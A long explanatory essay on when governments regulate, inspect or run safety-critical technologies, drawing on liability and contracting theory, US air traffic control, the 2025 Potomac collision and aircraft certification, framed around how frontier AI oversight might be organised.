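# When states regulate or operate safety-critical technologies themselves, and whether frontier AI should be handled the same way

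## What a state can do about a dangerous technology, and why it goes beyond setting rules

Governments control most dangerous technologies by writing rules and punishing whoever breaks them, but for a few they do much more. In the United States, officials approve each new airliner design and each new medicine before anyone may sell it, government inspectors work full time at nuclear power stations, and public employees direct aircraft in flight. These arrangements determine whether the organisation that built a dangerous system or somebody else decides that it is safe enough to run.

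By late 2026 this had become a pressing question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in which companies build the systems and decide what happens to them, independent evaluators can examine the systems and warn of problems, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Under the paper's definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt the system in time to make a difference, and who are held accountable if they fail to do so. The definition applies equally well to older technologies, where an inspector who can only write reports has far less control than one who can shut a plant.

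A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at a year behind the best model, so the category moves as the technology improves. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Its value depends heavily on how much access evaluators have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including its internal activity, and lets evaluators retrain it.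 Black-box testing can miss a dangerous capability because safeguards may hide it and a refusal can look like an inability. Deployment means making a model available for use, either to outsiders (release) or inside the company that built it (internal deployment). Most outside testing has taken place shortly before release, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks also depend on how developers use their models internally.

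### The range of state roles

From lightest to heaviest, a state can take seven roles:

1. Rule-setting: the state writes a standard and leaves firms to comply, as with procedures for pasteurising milk.
2. Required disclosure: firms must publish what they do about a risk. California's SB 53, the subject of Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, obliges large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks.
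3. Approval before use: a firm tests its product and may not proceed until a regulator has judged the results. The United States adopted this rule for medicines after a 1937 disaster in which a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people.
4. On-site inspection: the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons contractors' plants to watch the work as it happens, a practice that *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) holds up as a model for AI.
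5. Testing by the state's own staff: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested frontier models before release.
6. Operation: the state runs the system day to day, as the US government does with air traffic control.
7. Ownership: the state holds the dangerous asset itself, as nuclear-armed states hold their warheads.

States combine these roles freely, and deeper involvement does not always bring more authority. An agency can test a product thoroughly and still have no power to keep it off the market. CAISI worked with developers under voluntary agreements, and *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected to a federal review plan, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The owner and the operator can also be different, since a government may own a prison and sell a company the right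 to run it. Some proposals have called for international control. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance.

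### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

The most general reason for a state to get involved is harm to third parties. People who live downstream of a dam cannot refuse its risks the way a customer can refuse to buy a risky product, and the dam's owner can ignore the danger to them unless the law intervenes. The ordinary legal remedy is liability, which requires whoever causes the damage to pay for it and so gives them a reason to take care.

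Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations that determine whether the state should rely on liability or regulate: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. To illustrate the second, suppose a firm worth 10 billion dollars runs a 1% risk of causing 100 billion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, but the firm can lose no more than it has, so its expected liability is 1% of 10 billion, or 100 million.

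A safeguard that costs 300 million dollars and halves the risk would be worth buying, because it would spare the public 500 million dollars of expected harm. But the firm would turn it down, because it would reduce its own expected liability by only 50 million. In general, this firm will buy only those precautions that prevent at least ten dollars of expected harm for every dollar they cost. If the potential harm rose to a trillion dollars, the firm's expected liability would still be 100 million, and it would have no more reason to be careful.

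A formal version appears in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm if one occurs. Society wants the value of *x* that minimises

x + p(x) · h.

A firm with assets *y*, whose victims will sue with probability *q*, minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

The firm therefore takes too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause or victims might not sue. Victims often don't sue, because they may be unable to trace an illness to its source or may each have lost too little to justify a case. In the example above, a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit would cut the firm's expected liability further, to 50 million dollars. Large firms can also take too little care because, as Shavell notes, the harm they could cause is often large relative to their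 assets.

Regulation has a different weakness. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard to fit the average. Safer parties then spend more on care than they should, and more dangerous ones spend too little. In his numerical example, the possible harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, and also when the figures are $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, regulation does better.

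Using liability and a safety standard together is often better than using either alone. In the two cases where liability is fairly strong, the best combination includes a lower standard, $70 in one case and $76 in the other, because the threat of a suit pushes the more dangerous parties well above the minimum. When liability is weak enough, adding it to the standard brings no benefit. Other things equal, a firm whose assets cover a tenth of the harm it might cause is well within that range.

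Two points qualify this argument. Liability costs less to enforce, as Shavell (2012) argued, because courts examine conduct only after harm occurs, whereas regulators have to check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. Lawmakers can also reduce the shortfall directly by requiring firms to hold a minimum of assets or insurance, as many places do with drivers, though someone has to be willing to insure the risk. More importantly for the choice among roles, Shavell's argument supports a binding safety standard but leaves open who should gather the evidence that a firm has met it.

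### Information, coordination, secrets and trust

States move from setting rules to inspecting and testing when firms hold information that officials lack. In Shavell's model, a firm's superior knowledge favours liability, because the firm then decides how to handle the danger it understands best. This works only if the firm would have to pay for the harm caused by a bad decision. If it would avoid paying for most of that harm, it has little reason to act on what it knows or tell anyone, so officials have to obtain the information themselves. The information gap is wide in AI. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies hold and protect most of the data, logs and model access that a proper evaluation requires. Private auditors can close some of this gap, but *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi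 and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies tend to do more of the work where the stakes for outsiders are high and checking is costly.

Some systems also need a single coordinator. Two pilots can each follow a sensible route and still collide if nobody sees both aircraft. The need for one operator does not by itself show that it must be a government department, since a state could give a company the monopoly and supervise it.

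The need for secrecy further limits a state's options. Testing whether a product would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require knowledge that a state shares with very few people, and publishing the results may be dangerous. Public bodies already have the clearances and legal mandates for such work. A government can also clear private specialists, so secrecy is a stronger reason for the state to control the test than for civil servants to carry out every part of it.

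Industry itself sometimes argues that state action is needed to win public trust. Leaders of the early American aircraft business championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety. A careful company can lose customers after a careless rival's accident because distrust spreads between firms, as it did after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. A government agency's assessment of safety helps if people believe the agency is competent and independent. Otherwise, they may just distrust the government instead.

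### When to run the service and when to hire a contractor

These arguments usually don't justify public operation, because a state that wants a service can usually pay a company to provide it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) has become a standard account of when a state should do so. It argues that if officials could write everything they wanted into a contract, it would make no difference who did the work. But real contracts don't cover everything, and whoever controls the facility decides what happens in the cases they leave out.

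In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. Neither change breaches the contract. A private operator can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the public bears the loss of quality. A public manager needs the government's approval, so their negotiations take that loss into account. But the public manager keeps at most half of the net gain from any improvement, and less if the government can easily replace the manager, which leaves little incentive to improve anything.

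In the model, a private operator puts too much effort into cutting costs and a public manager puts in too little. If *c′* is the saving from a little more effort, *b′* is the quality it destroys, and the effort itself costs 1, the best level of effort for society is where c′ − b′ = 1. The private operator stops where c′ = 1. The public manager stops where (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how hard the manager is to replace. Private operation is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower.

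Suppose a contractor running a hazardous plant can save 10 million dollars a year by putting less experienced people on the night shift, at a cost to the public of 9 million in added risk. Society gains only 1 million, but the contractor considers only its own saving of 10 million. If the added risk were worth 30 million, the contractor would still have the same incentive to make the change, even though society would lose 20 million. Hart and his colleagues exclude this second case by assumption, remarking that it would be easy to analyse. It is the case to worry about when a technology's failures are catastrophic, so their argument for public control is stronger for such a technology than in their published model.

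The argument is strong only where a contract cannot specify the quality that matters. Hart and colleagues favour private manufacture of weapons, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters greatly. They are wary of private maximum-security prisons, because nobody can specify in advance when a guard should use force. Their evidence on prisons is suggestive at best. In a Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the state's evaluators played down the gap because the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

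Nuclear weapons are their extreme case. A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach a contract, and by then it might be too late. They also observe that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. The same reasoning therefore applies to a regulator's rulebook. A rule and a test may be enough when officials can turn safety into a measurable requirement. Otherwise, officials need people on site or control of the system itself.

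How weak incentives must be in the public sector is debatable. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later reply, attributes their weakness to softer public budgets instead of assuming that public managers are easier to replace.

### What a heavier role can cost

The usual objection to close supervision is regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger grows when officials depend on that industry for information, staff and advice. Hatheway also complained that, under the federal plan of May 2026, AI company executives would sit on the group designing the reviews of their own models. Public operation removes the private firm, but it leaves the state judging its own conduct and brings political distortions of its own. Hart and colleagues show that politicians who take bribes will privatise too much, because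 firms will pay to win contracts, while politicians who reward public-sector unions will privatise too little.

Regulators that lack expertise also tend to be slow. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to audit frontier AI, or adapt quickly enough as the technology changes. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. An agency short of skilled staff may approve products without enough scrutiny or delay them. Both do harm, but the people who would have benefited from a delayed product are harder to count than those harmed by an unsafe one. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision, partly because of this shortage and partly to keep any single institution from holding too much power over AI.

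That last worry is the hardest to address with more money or better recruitment, because an official who can stop a dangerous product can also stop one for political reasons. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, rejects a licensing body for frontier AI partly because it would concentrate too much power over such a general technology. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. Published criteria offer partial protection. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of American export controls. The government kept its assessment methods classified but published the thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out whether the rules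 applied to them.

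## Air traffic control: the state as operator

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding in flight and on the ground at airports. In the United States, a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs it. The FAA's operating branch, the Air Traffic Organization, had about 35,000 employees in 2017, including more than 14,000 controllers, according to the Congressional Research Service study *Air Traffic Inc*. The FAA both operates this system and regulates aviation, writing the country's safety rules and approving aircraft designs.

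### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Airspace planners divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of air with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. One controller, often with an assistant, is responsible for all the controlled flights in a sector and normally talks to them on a single radio frequency. The controller has to keep every pair of aircraft a minimum distance apart. For airliners cruising under radar control in the United States, the usual minimum is either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so one jet may pass directly above another if there are 1,000 feet between them. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is usually 3 miles.

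These distances are short at airliner speeds. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would use up a 5-mile gap in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore have to notice a conflict and change an aircraft's height, heading or speed minutes in advance.

As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, its controller offers it to the next sector's controller, who has to accept it before the aircraft crosses the boundary. The pilot then switches to the new frequency. Because of this handover, somebody is always responsible for the aircraft, and everyone knows who it is. A controller with too much traffic can also refuse more aircraft, which then back up into the previous sector.

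To prevent this, a central office limits the flow of traffic. If an airport can land 30 aircraft an hour and airlines have scheduled 40, the queue grows by ten aircraft an hour, and it is safer and cheaper for them to wait on the ground before they take off. The FAA's command centre can delay departures, require a set number of miles between aircraft on the same route, or halt departures, which it calls a ground stop.

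Two operators would find it hard to compete inside one sector. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, any of which might collide. If two companies each controlled ten of the aircraft, 100 of the pairs, more than half, would include one aircraft from each company. For each of those pairs, the controllers at both companies would need to know what the other was about to do.

Different operators can work next to each other, however, because controllers can hand aircraft over between organisations as well as within one. When the Congressional Research Service compared Europe with the United States, Europe had 37 separate operators. They ran 63 en route centres, which handle aircraft at cruising height, while the United States covered a slightly smaller area with 21. The European operators handled 63% as much traffic as the American centres. Splitting up the airspace is probably one reason for the duplication.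 So each block of airspace needs a single operator, public or private, and larger blocks bring savings.

### How the US government came to run it

Airlines ran the first American air traffic control centres. They opened one at Newark, New Jersey, in December 1935, and others soon followed at Chicago and Cleveland. Competing companies were flying into the same airports in cloud and needed someone to sequence their aircraft. But the airlines had no authority over private or military pilots. On 6 July 1936 the Bureau of Air Commerce, a federal office, took over the three centres with a staff of 15.

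For the next twenty years much of the sky remained uncontrolled. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard the two planes. Both were in airspace where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. A controller in Salt Lake City could have worked out from position reports that the planes would cross the same line at the same altitude and at about the same minute, but he had no duty to warn them.

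Congress responded by funding radar and passing the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, which controlled the airspace shared by civil and military aircraft and took over the writing of safety rules from a separate board. The same agency therefore ran air traffic control and regulated aviation safety. In 1967 it became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the new Department of Transportation, and accident investigation went to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no power to make rules.

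In August 1981 the controllers' union went on strike, although federal employees may not legally do so. President Reagan ordered the strikers back within 48 hours and dismissed more than 11,000 who stayed out. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced schedule of flights running. Public ownership did not prevent the strike, but it gave the president direct authority over the workforce.

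### An "inherently governmental function"

The strike also brought private companies back. In 1982 the FAA began paying contractors to staff control towers at five quiet airports. The programme had 27 towers by 1993 and 253 by January 2017, about half the country's towers. Three companies employ the controllers in them. The FAA kept all its radar facilities, which handle traffic between airports and on the way into and out of busy ones.

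President Clinton nearly ruled out this arrangement in December 2000. His Executive Order 13180, which created the Air Traffic Organization, described air traffic services as "an inherently governmental function". The White House budget office uses that term for work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. But private employees were already controlling traffic in American towers, and the FAA faced lawsuits over them. In June 2002 President George W. Bush removed the phrase with Executive Order 13264. Some members of Congress then tried to ban privatisation by law, but dropped the ban from the final 2003 act after the FAA promised not to move towards privatisation before the end of fiscal year 2004.

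The budget office's definition could not have settled whether the label applies, because people would still disagree about whether the public interest requires government controllers. One argument for the label is that controllers give instructions that pilots must by law obey, and decide who waits when an airport is full. But a contractor's controllers do the same under FAA rules, and the government can take the contract away. It is more useful to ask whether the contractors' towers are less safe.

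In 2003 the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, compared 12 contract towers with similar towers run by the FAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the audit, the contract towers cost on average $917,000 a year less, mainly because they employed fewer people and paid them less. The auditors found no notable difference in safety.

This is fairly good evidence that a private company can run a small tower adequately under FAA rules, but weak evidence about anything larger. Quiet towers have so few serious incidents in any year that data from 12 of them could miss a real difference in safety. Many contract controllers had trained in the armed forces, and some at the FAA, so part of the saving depends on training that taxpayers had already paid for.

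### Canada, Britain and Germany

Other countries have gone further than contract towers. Between 1987 and 2005, 38 of them turned their whole air traffic service over to an organisation that runs as a business, according to *Air Traffic Control* (2005), a study by the US Government Accountability Office. The state still owns most of these organisations. They usually charge airlines for the service, borrow money for equipment, and answer to a separate safety regulator.

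Canada went the furthest, selling its system in 1996 to Nav Canada, a private company with no shareholders. Airlines appoint four of the 15 directors, the government three, employees two, and private and business aviation one. Those ten choose four outsiders, and the chief executive takes the last seat. The company may not make a profit, so it puts any surplus back into the business or uses it to lower charges. No owner can pocket the savings from a cut in quality, which removes much of the danger that Hart and colleagues saw in private operation. Airlines still benefit from lower charges, however. The transport minister can also order Nav Canada to maintain or increase its services for safety reasons.

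The sale was contentious. Nav Canada paid about $1.5 billion for the system, which an outside valuation had put at $2.3 billion or more. The company and the transport department both disputed that estimate.

Britain's air traffic control operator, NATS, is a partnership that is allowed to make a profit and has had both public and private owners since 2001. By 2017 the government held 49% and a special controlling share, a group of airlines and financial investors held 42%, staff held 5%, and the owner of Heathrow Airport held 4%. The Civil Aviation Authority, a public regulator, supervises safety and caps the prices of en route services.

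The airlines had borrowed most of the purchase price, and the company carried the debt. When transatlantic travel collapsed after the attacks of September 2001, the company's revenue fell by 15%, while about 95% of its costs were fixed. By early 2002 it was close to insolvency. The government and the airport company each put in £65 million as part of a rescue. No government could let its air traffic control shut down, so the British state had kept much of the financial risk after selling half the business.

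In 1993 Germany moved its air traffic control service into a state-owned company, DFS, which is funded entirely by users' fees. Officials had concluded that the annual federal budget would delay new equipment, and controllers wanted better pay than the civil service offered. Lawyers had read the constitution as reserving the work for civil servants, much as Clinton's order would have done, which made the change difficult until parliament amended the constitution in 1992. A later government planned to sell 74.9% of DFS to investors. In 2006 the federal president refused to sign the law, saying the constitution did not allow the state to give up that much control.

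### Which kind of operator does better

For its 2005 study, GAO visited these three countries as well as Australia and New Zealand, interviewed managers, unions, regulators and airlines, and collected the operators' own figures. It concluded that safety had stayed the same or improved in all five. Germany recorded 23 incidents of aircraft coming too close in 1995 and 8 in 2003. NATS recorded 9 of the most dangerous such incidents in 2001 and 1 in 2004. In Canada, the rate at which aircraft broke the separation minimum fell from 0.96 per 100,000 flights handled in 1999/2000 to 0.79 in 2003/04.

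These figures can't show how the change of operator affected safety. The German and Canadian figures begin years after the change, and the British ones begin in the year it happened. GAO warned that before-and-after comparisons were generally not possible because the old government departments had seldom collected comparable data. The Canadian improvement is also small. At about 6 million flights a year, it is a drop from roughly 58 incidents to 47, which could easily be chance. Still, the figures make it unlikely that businesses cut costs until safety visibly collapsed, the disaster some opponents had predicted.

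The evidence on cost and speed is somewhat stronger, though most of it also comes from the operators. Nav Canada cut 1,100 mostly administrative jobs, 17% of its workforce, and its managers estimated that it was producing new technology faster than the government had and at half the cost. The average delay per flight at NATS fell from 2.7 minutes in 2002 to 0.74 in 2003. Private pilots were often worse off, because some countries that had charged them only fuel tax began charging them fees.

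A 2009 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that between 1997 and 2004, costs per flight fell by 5% to 15% at the operators in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, but rose by more than 20% at the FAA. Costs also fell by about 15% in France, where a government agency runs the service, so being a government agency does not fully explain the increase at the FAA.

Americans usually compare their air traffic control system with Canada's. In 2014 an hour of controlled flight cost $465 at the FAA and $321 at Nav Canada. Controllers accounted for about $110 of the American figure and $123 of the Canadian one, so the entire gap was in other costs, such as equipment, administration and other staff. This fits the claim that a company can buy technology and organise itself more cheaply than a government agency, but doesn't prove it. Nav Canada handles only a little over a tenth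 of the FAA's traffic, and no foreign operator resembles the FAA in size or complexity.

The Congressional Research Service found no conclusive evidence that any model was better or worse than the others on productivity, cost, service, safety or security. The data are too limited to rule out substantial differences between the models. Serious accidents are so rare that even a large difference in risk could go undetected for decades.

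Staffing the regulator was a practical problem in several countries. When Canada separated the operator from the regulator, many of the government's safety staff moved to Nav Canada, and for six months the regulator had too few people to inspect on time. British and German officials also worried that it would be hard to hire experts because the operators could pay them more.

### The collision near Washington

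On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac from Washington. The collision happened over the river, half a mile from the airport, and killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air accident since 2001, and it happened in some of the most closely controlled airspace in the country.

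Controllers there often used a procedure called visual separation. When a pilot reports seeing another aircraft, the controller may let that pilot take responsibility for staying clear of it, and the usual minimum distances no longer apply. This lets more aircraft through, but it depends on the pilot looking at the right aircraft.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found that the helicopter's instructor pilot told the tower he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, though he had not positively identified it. Poor radio reception had kept his crew from hearing that the jet was circling to a different runway. Errors in the helicopter's altimeters, which the Army had not properly explained to its pilots, led the crew to fly above the maximum height for their route. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and they noticed it only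 about a second before impact.

One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners that night because the supervisor had not separated the two positions. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but the NTSB found that enough people were present to split the work and that a shortage was not the reason for combining the positions. Until 2023 the tower's rules had required supervisors to record when and why they combined them. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to think about the risk.

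The larger fault was in the design of the airspace. The FAA had placed a helicopter route along the river, under the path to one of the runways. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said this left 75 feet of separation at best, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). She also said the FAA's own systems held reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft.

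After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers from the tower proposed moving or abolishing the route. Neither happened, and members recalled that higher management did not explain why. The group then asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground. The agency's rules also called for annual reviews of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that it had carried them out around Washington.

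In its probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's route design and its failures to review the route and act on warnings. It also blamed the crew's failure to stay clear, the overloaded tower team and the Army. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

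The case complicates Hart and colleagues' argument for public operation. Nobody at the FAA stood to make money from visual separation, but pressure to keep traffic moving had the effect that a profit motive might have had. Airlines wanted to land more flights, managers resisted proposals to accept fewer, and controllers told investigators that they had got used to making it work.

### When the operator regulates itself

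Reagan National is also an example of what can happen when one agency both runs a service and judges its safety. Such an agency has to weigh a possible hazard against delays that airlines and Congress will blame it for, and it may have to admit that its own earlier decision was wrong. In 2004 the FAA set up an office to oversee the Air Traffic Organization independently, but both still answer to the same administrator, and the dangerous route stayed in place for another two decades.

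All five countries in the 2005 study had given safety regulation to a body outside the operator. People GAO interviewed there said the separation had strengthened regulation. This is opinion, but some of it came from people who would have had reason to complain if the separation had made things worse.

An accident in Europe shows that separating the regulator from the operator is not enough. On the night of 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled by the Swiss company Skyguide, and 71 people died. Skyguide had an outside regulator, the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. In both accidents one controller was doing two jobs under an arrangement that had become routine. Critics of privatisation often cite the Überlingen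 accident, although the Swiss state has owned almost all of Skyguide's shares.

The FAA has an outside critic, the NTSB, which can investigate thoroughly but cannot issue orders. In a statement attached to the final report, Homendy noted that the board had issued 40 recommendations after two earlier airline crashes and had closed 13 of those addressed to the FAA, judging the response unacceptable because the agency took no action. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed test for control, the American system had people who could detect the danger and people who could challenge the decision, but none of them could close the route.

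The NTSB also found signs that staff were afraid to speak. Some would talk to investigators only because they had retired or were about to, and at the public hearing the board had to seat FAA managers away from their subordinates. The NTSB recommended that an independent panel review the safety culture of the Air Traffic Organization and that the inspector general conduct an audit. It did not recommend splitting the FAA. The FAA's own plan, announced in December 2025, is a single safety management system for the whole organisation. That may help information reach the right people, but it leaves the operator and its overseer in the same agency.

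### Old equipment and new proposals in late 2026

On 13 November 2026 a communications failure hit all 22 of the FAA's en route centres, and the agency stopped departures across the country (AVweb, *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said overloaded switches and routers had begun giving inconsistent data, so controllers shut down the affected systems. Departures resumed after more than four hours, by which time airlines had cancelled or were about to cancel roughly 10,000 flights (The Ritz Herald, *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure*, 2026). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001 (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026). The first followed a computer failure in January 2023.

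Stopping traffic was the safe response, and aircraft already in the air landed normally. But the failure showed a weakness of having a single operator, since one fault in a shared network grounded flights nationwide. Changing the owner would not remove that weakness, as a system failure at NATS in December 2014 also caused widespread delays and cancellations.

The government wants to solve these problems by spending more. Congress provided $12.5 billion for new equipment in 2025. The Modern Skies Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would add about $30 billion for aviation, including $10.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Backs Additional $30B for Air Traffic Control, Airport Modernization*. Four days after the ground stop, the administration asked for $50.1 billion, including $30.1 billion for air traffic systems, centres and towers.

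Cato Institute's *Trump Wants $50 Billion for Aviation, Congress Should Privatize Air Traffic Control* argues against the request. The institute, which favours small government, points out that the FAA had yet to spend $11.5 billion of the 2025 money, and that work on new hardware appears to have caused the ground stop. The Transportation Department had planned for the money to last until the end of 2028, so the unspent sum is less damning than it sounds. Still, the FAA has a poor record with large projects. In 1993 a federal review found that its modernisation plan was ten years behind schedule and 32% over budget, and NextGen, the later satellite-based system, also ran late.

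Supporters of privatisation blame the delays on annual budgets and federal purchasing rules. When the Clinton administration made this case in 1994, GAO rejected the claim about purchasing rules and attributed the delays to technical and managerial failures, some of them by private contractors. If GAO was right, a new corporation that took over the same managers and suppliers could have similar delays.

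The argument from unstable funding is harder to dismiss. Budget cuts in 2013 forced the FAA to put controllers on unpaid leave and nearly closed 125 contract towers. During the 2025 government shutdown, problems in air traffic control led to thousands of cancelled flights. The Cato Institute blames staff shortages for delays and expects that an operator with its own income would hire and keep people more easily.

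*ATC Privatization, Again?* (Ryan, 2026) described how the *Washington Post* had revived the debate over privatisation in October, before the ground stop. Proposals to privatise air traffic control go back to 1974 and have repeatedly failed in Congress, largely over who would control the new monopoly and who would pay. In 2016 a House committee approved a bill to create a nonprofit corporation, with airlines choosing the largest group of directors. Private pilots objected to the fees and business jet owners to the airlines' power, and the bill went no further. President Trump supported a similar plan in 2017, but by late 2026 his administration was asking for money to rebuild the government's system.

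Safety oversight remains a separate problem. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 19 November 2026) reported that the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, had called for stronger oversight at Reagan National and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle. A state can address weak oversight or unstable funding without privatisation, though its advocates often present it as a cure for both. In 1995 Australia split its aviation authority into an operator and a safety regulator and kept both in public hands. The operator is funded mainly by fees, as Germany's is.

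## Aircraft approval: a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA runs air traffic control itself, but private companies design and build the aircraft. No airline may carry passengers in a new design until the FAA has approved it, an arrangement known as approval regulation. The manufacturer's own employees make many of the necessary judgements on the FAA's behalf.

### The steps of approval

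The first step is a type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. The company then submits analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. A company that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way in 2017, as the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

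A production certificate covers the factory. To get one, the manufacturer has to show that its quality system can consistently reproduce the approved design. It has to repeat this step when it opens a new assembly line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering any 737s from there.

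Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

Oversight continues once the aircraft is in service. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious defects, and the FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or fly it differently. It can also ground every aircraft of a type.

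The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so the FAA judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

### Why the industry asked for rules

In the early 1920s an American could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Many pilots made a living flying surplus warplanes at fairs, and their crashes frightened off customers. A careful manufacturer had no convincing way to show a passenger, a bank or an insurer that its aircraft were better.

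The Air Commerce Act of 1926, which industry leaders had championed, put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The department issued its first type certificate in March 1927, for a small biplane called the Buhl Airster. Federal approval gave manufacturers an independent judgement of their aircraft.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rules for airliners are strictest about catastrophic failures, those likely to destroy the aircraft or kill most of the people aboard. Engineers must show that no such failure is likely during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. This means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, the limit that *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives for a function such as flight control.

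Regulators derived this number from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one failure per billion flight hours.

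No test programme can demonstrate a rate this low. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To bring 3/n down to one in a billion, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and 1,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years.

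Boeing flew its latest model, the 737 MAX 10, for more than 2,000 hours before the FAA approved it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). By the same formula, 2,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would show only that the rate is probably below one per 670 hours, which is 1.5 million times higher than the target for a single type of failure. Flight tests are still essential for checking whether the aircraft handles as the engineers predicted, but evidence about very rare failures has to come from other sources.

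### What fills the gap

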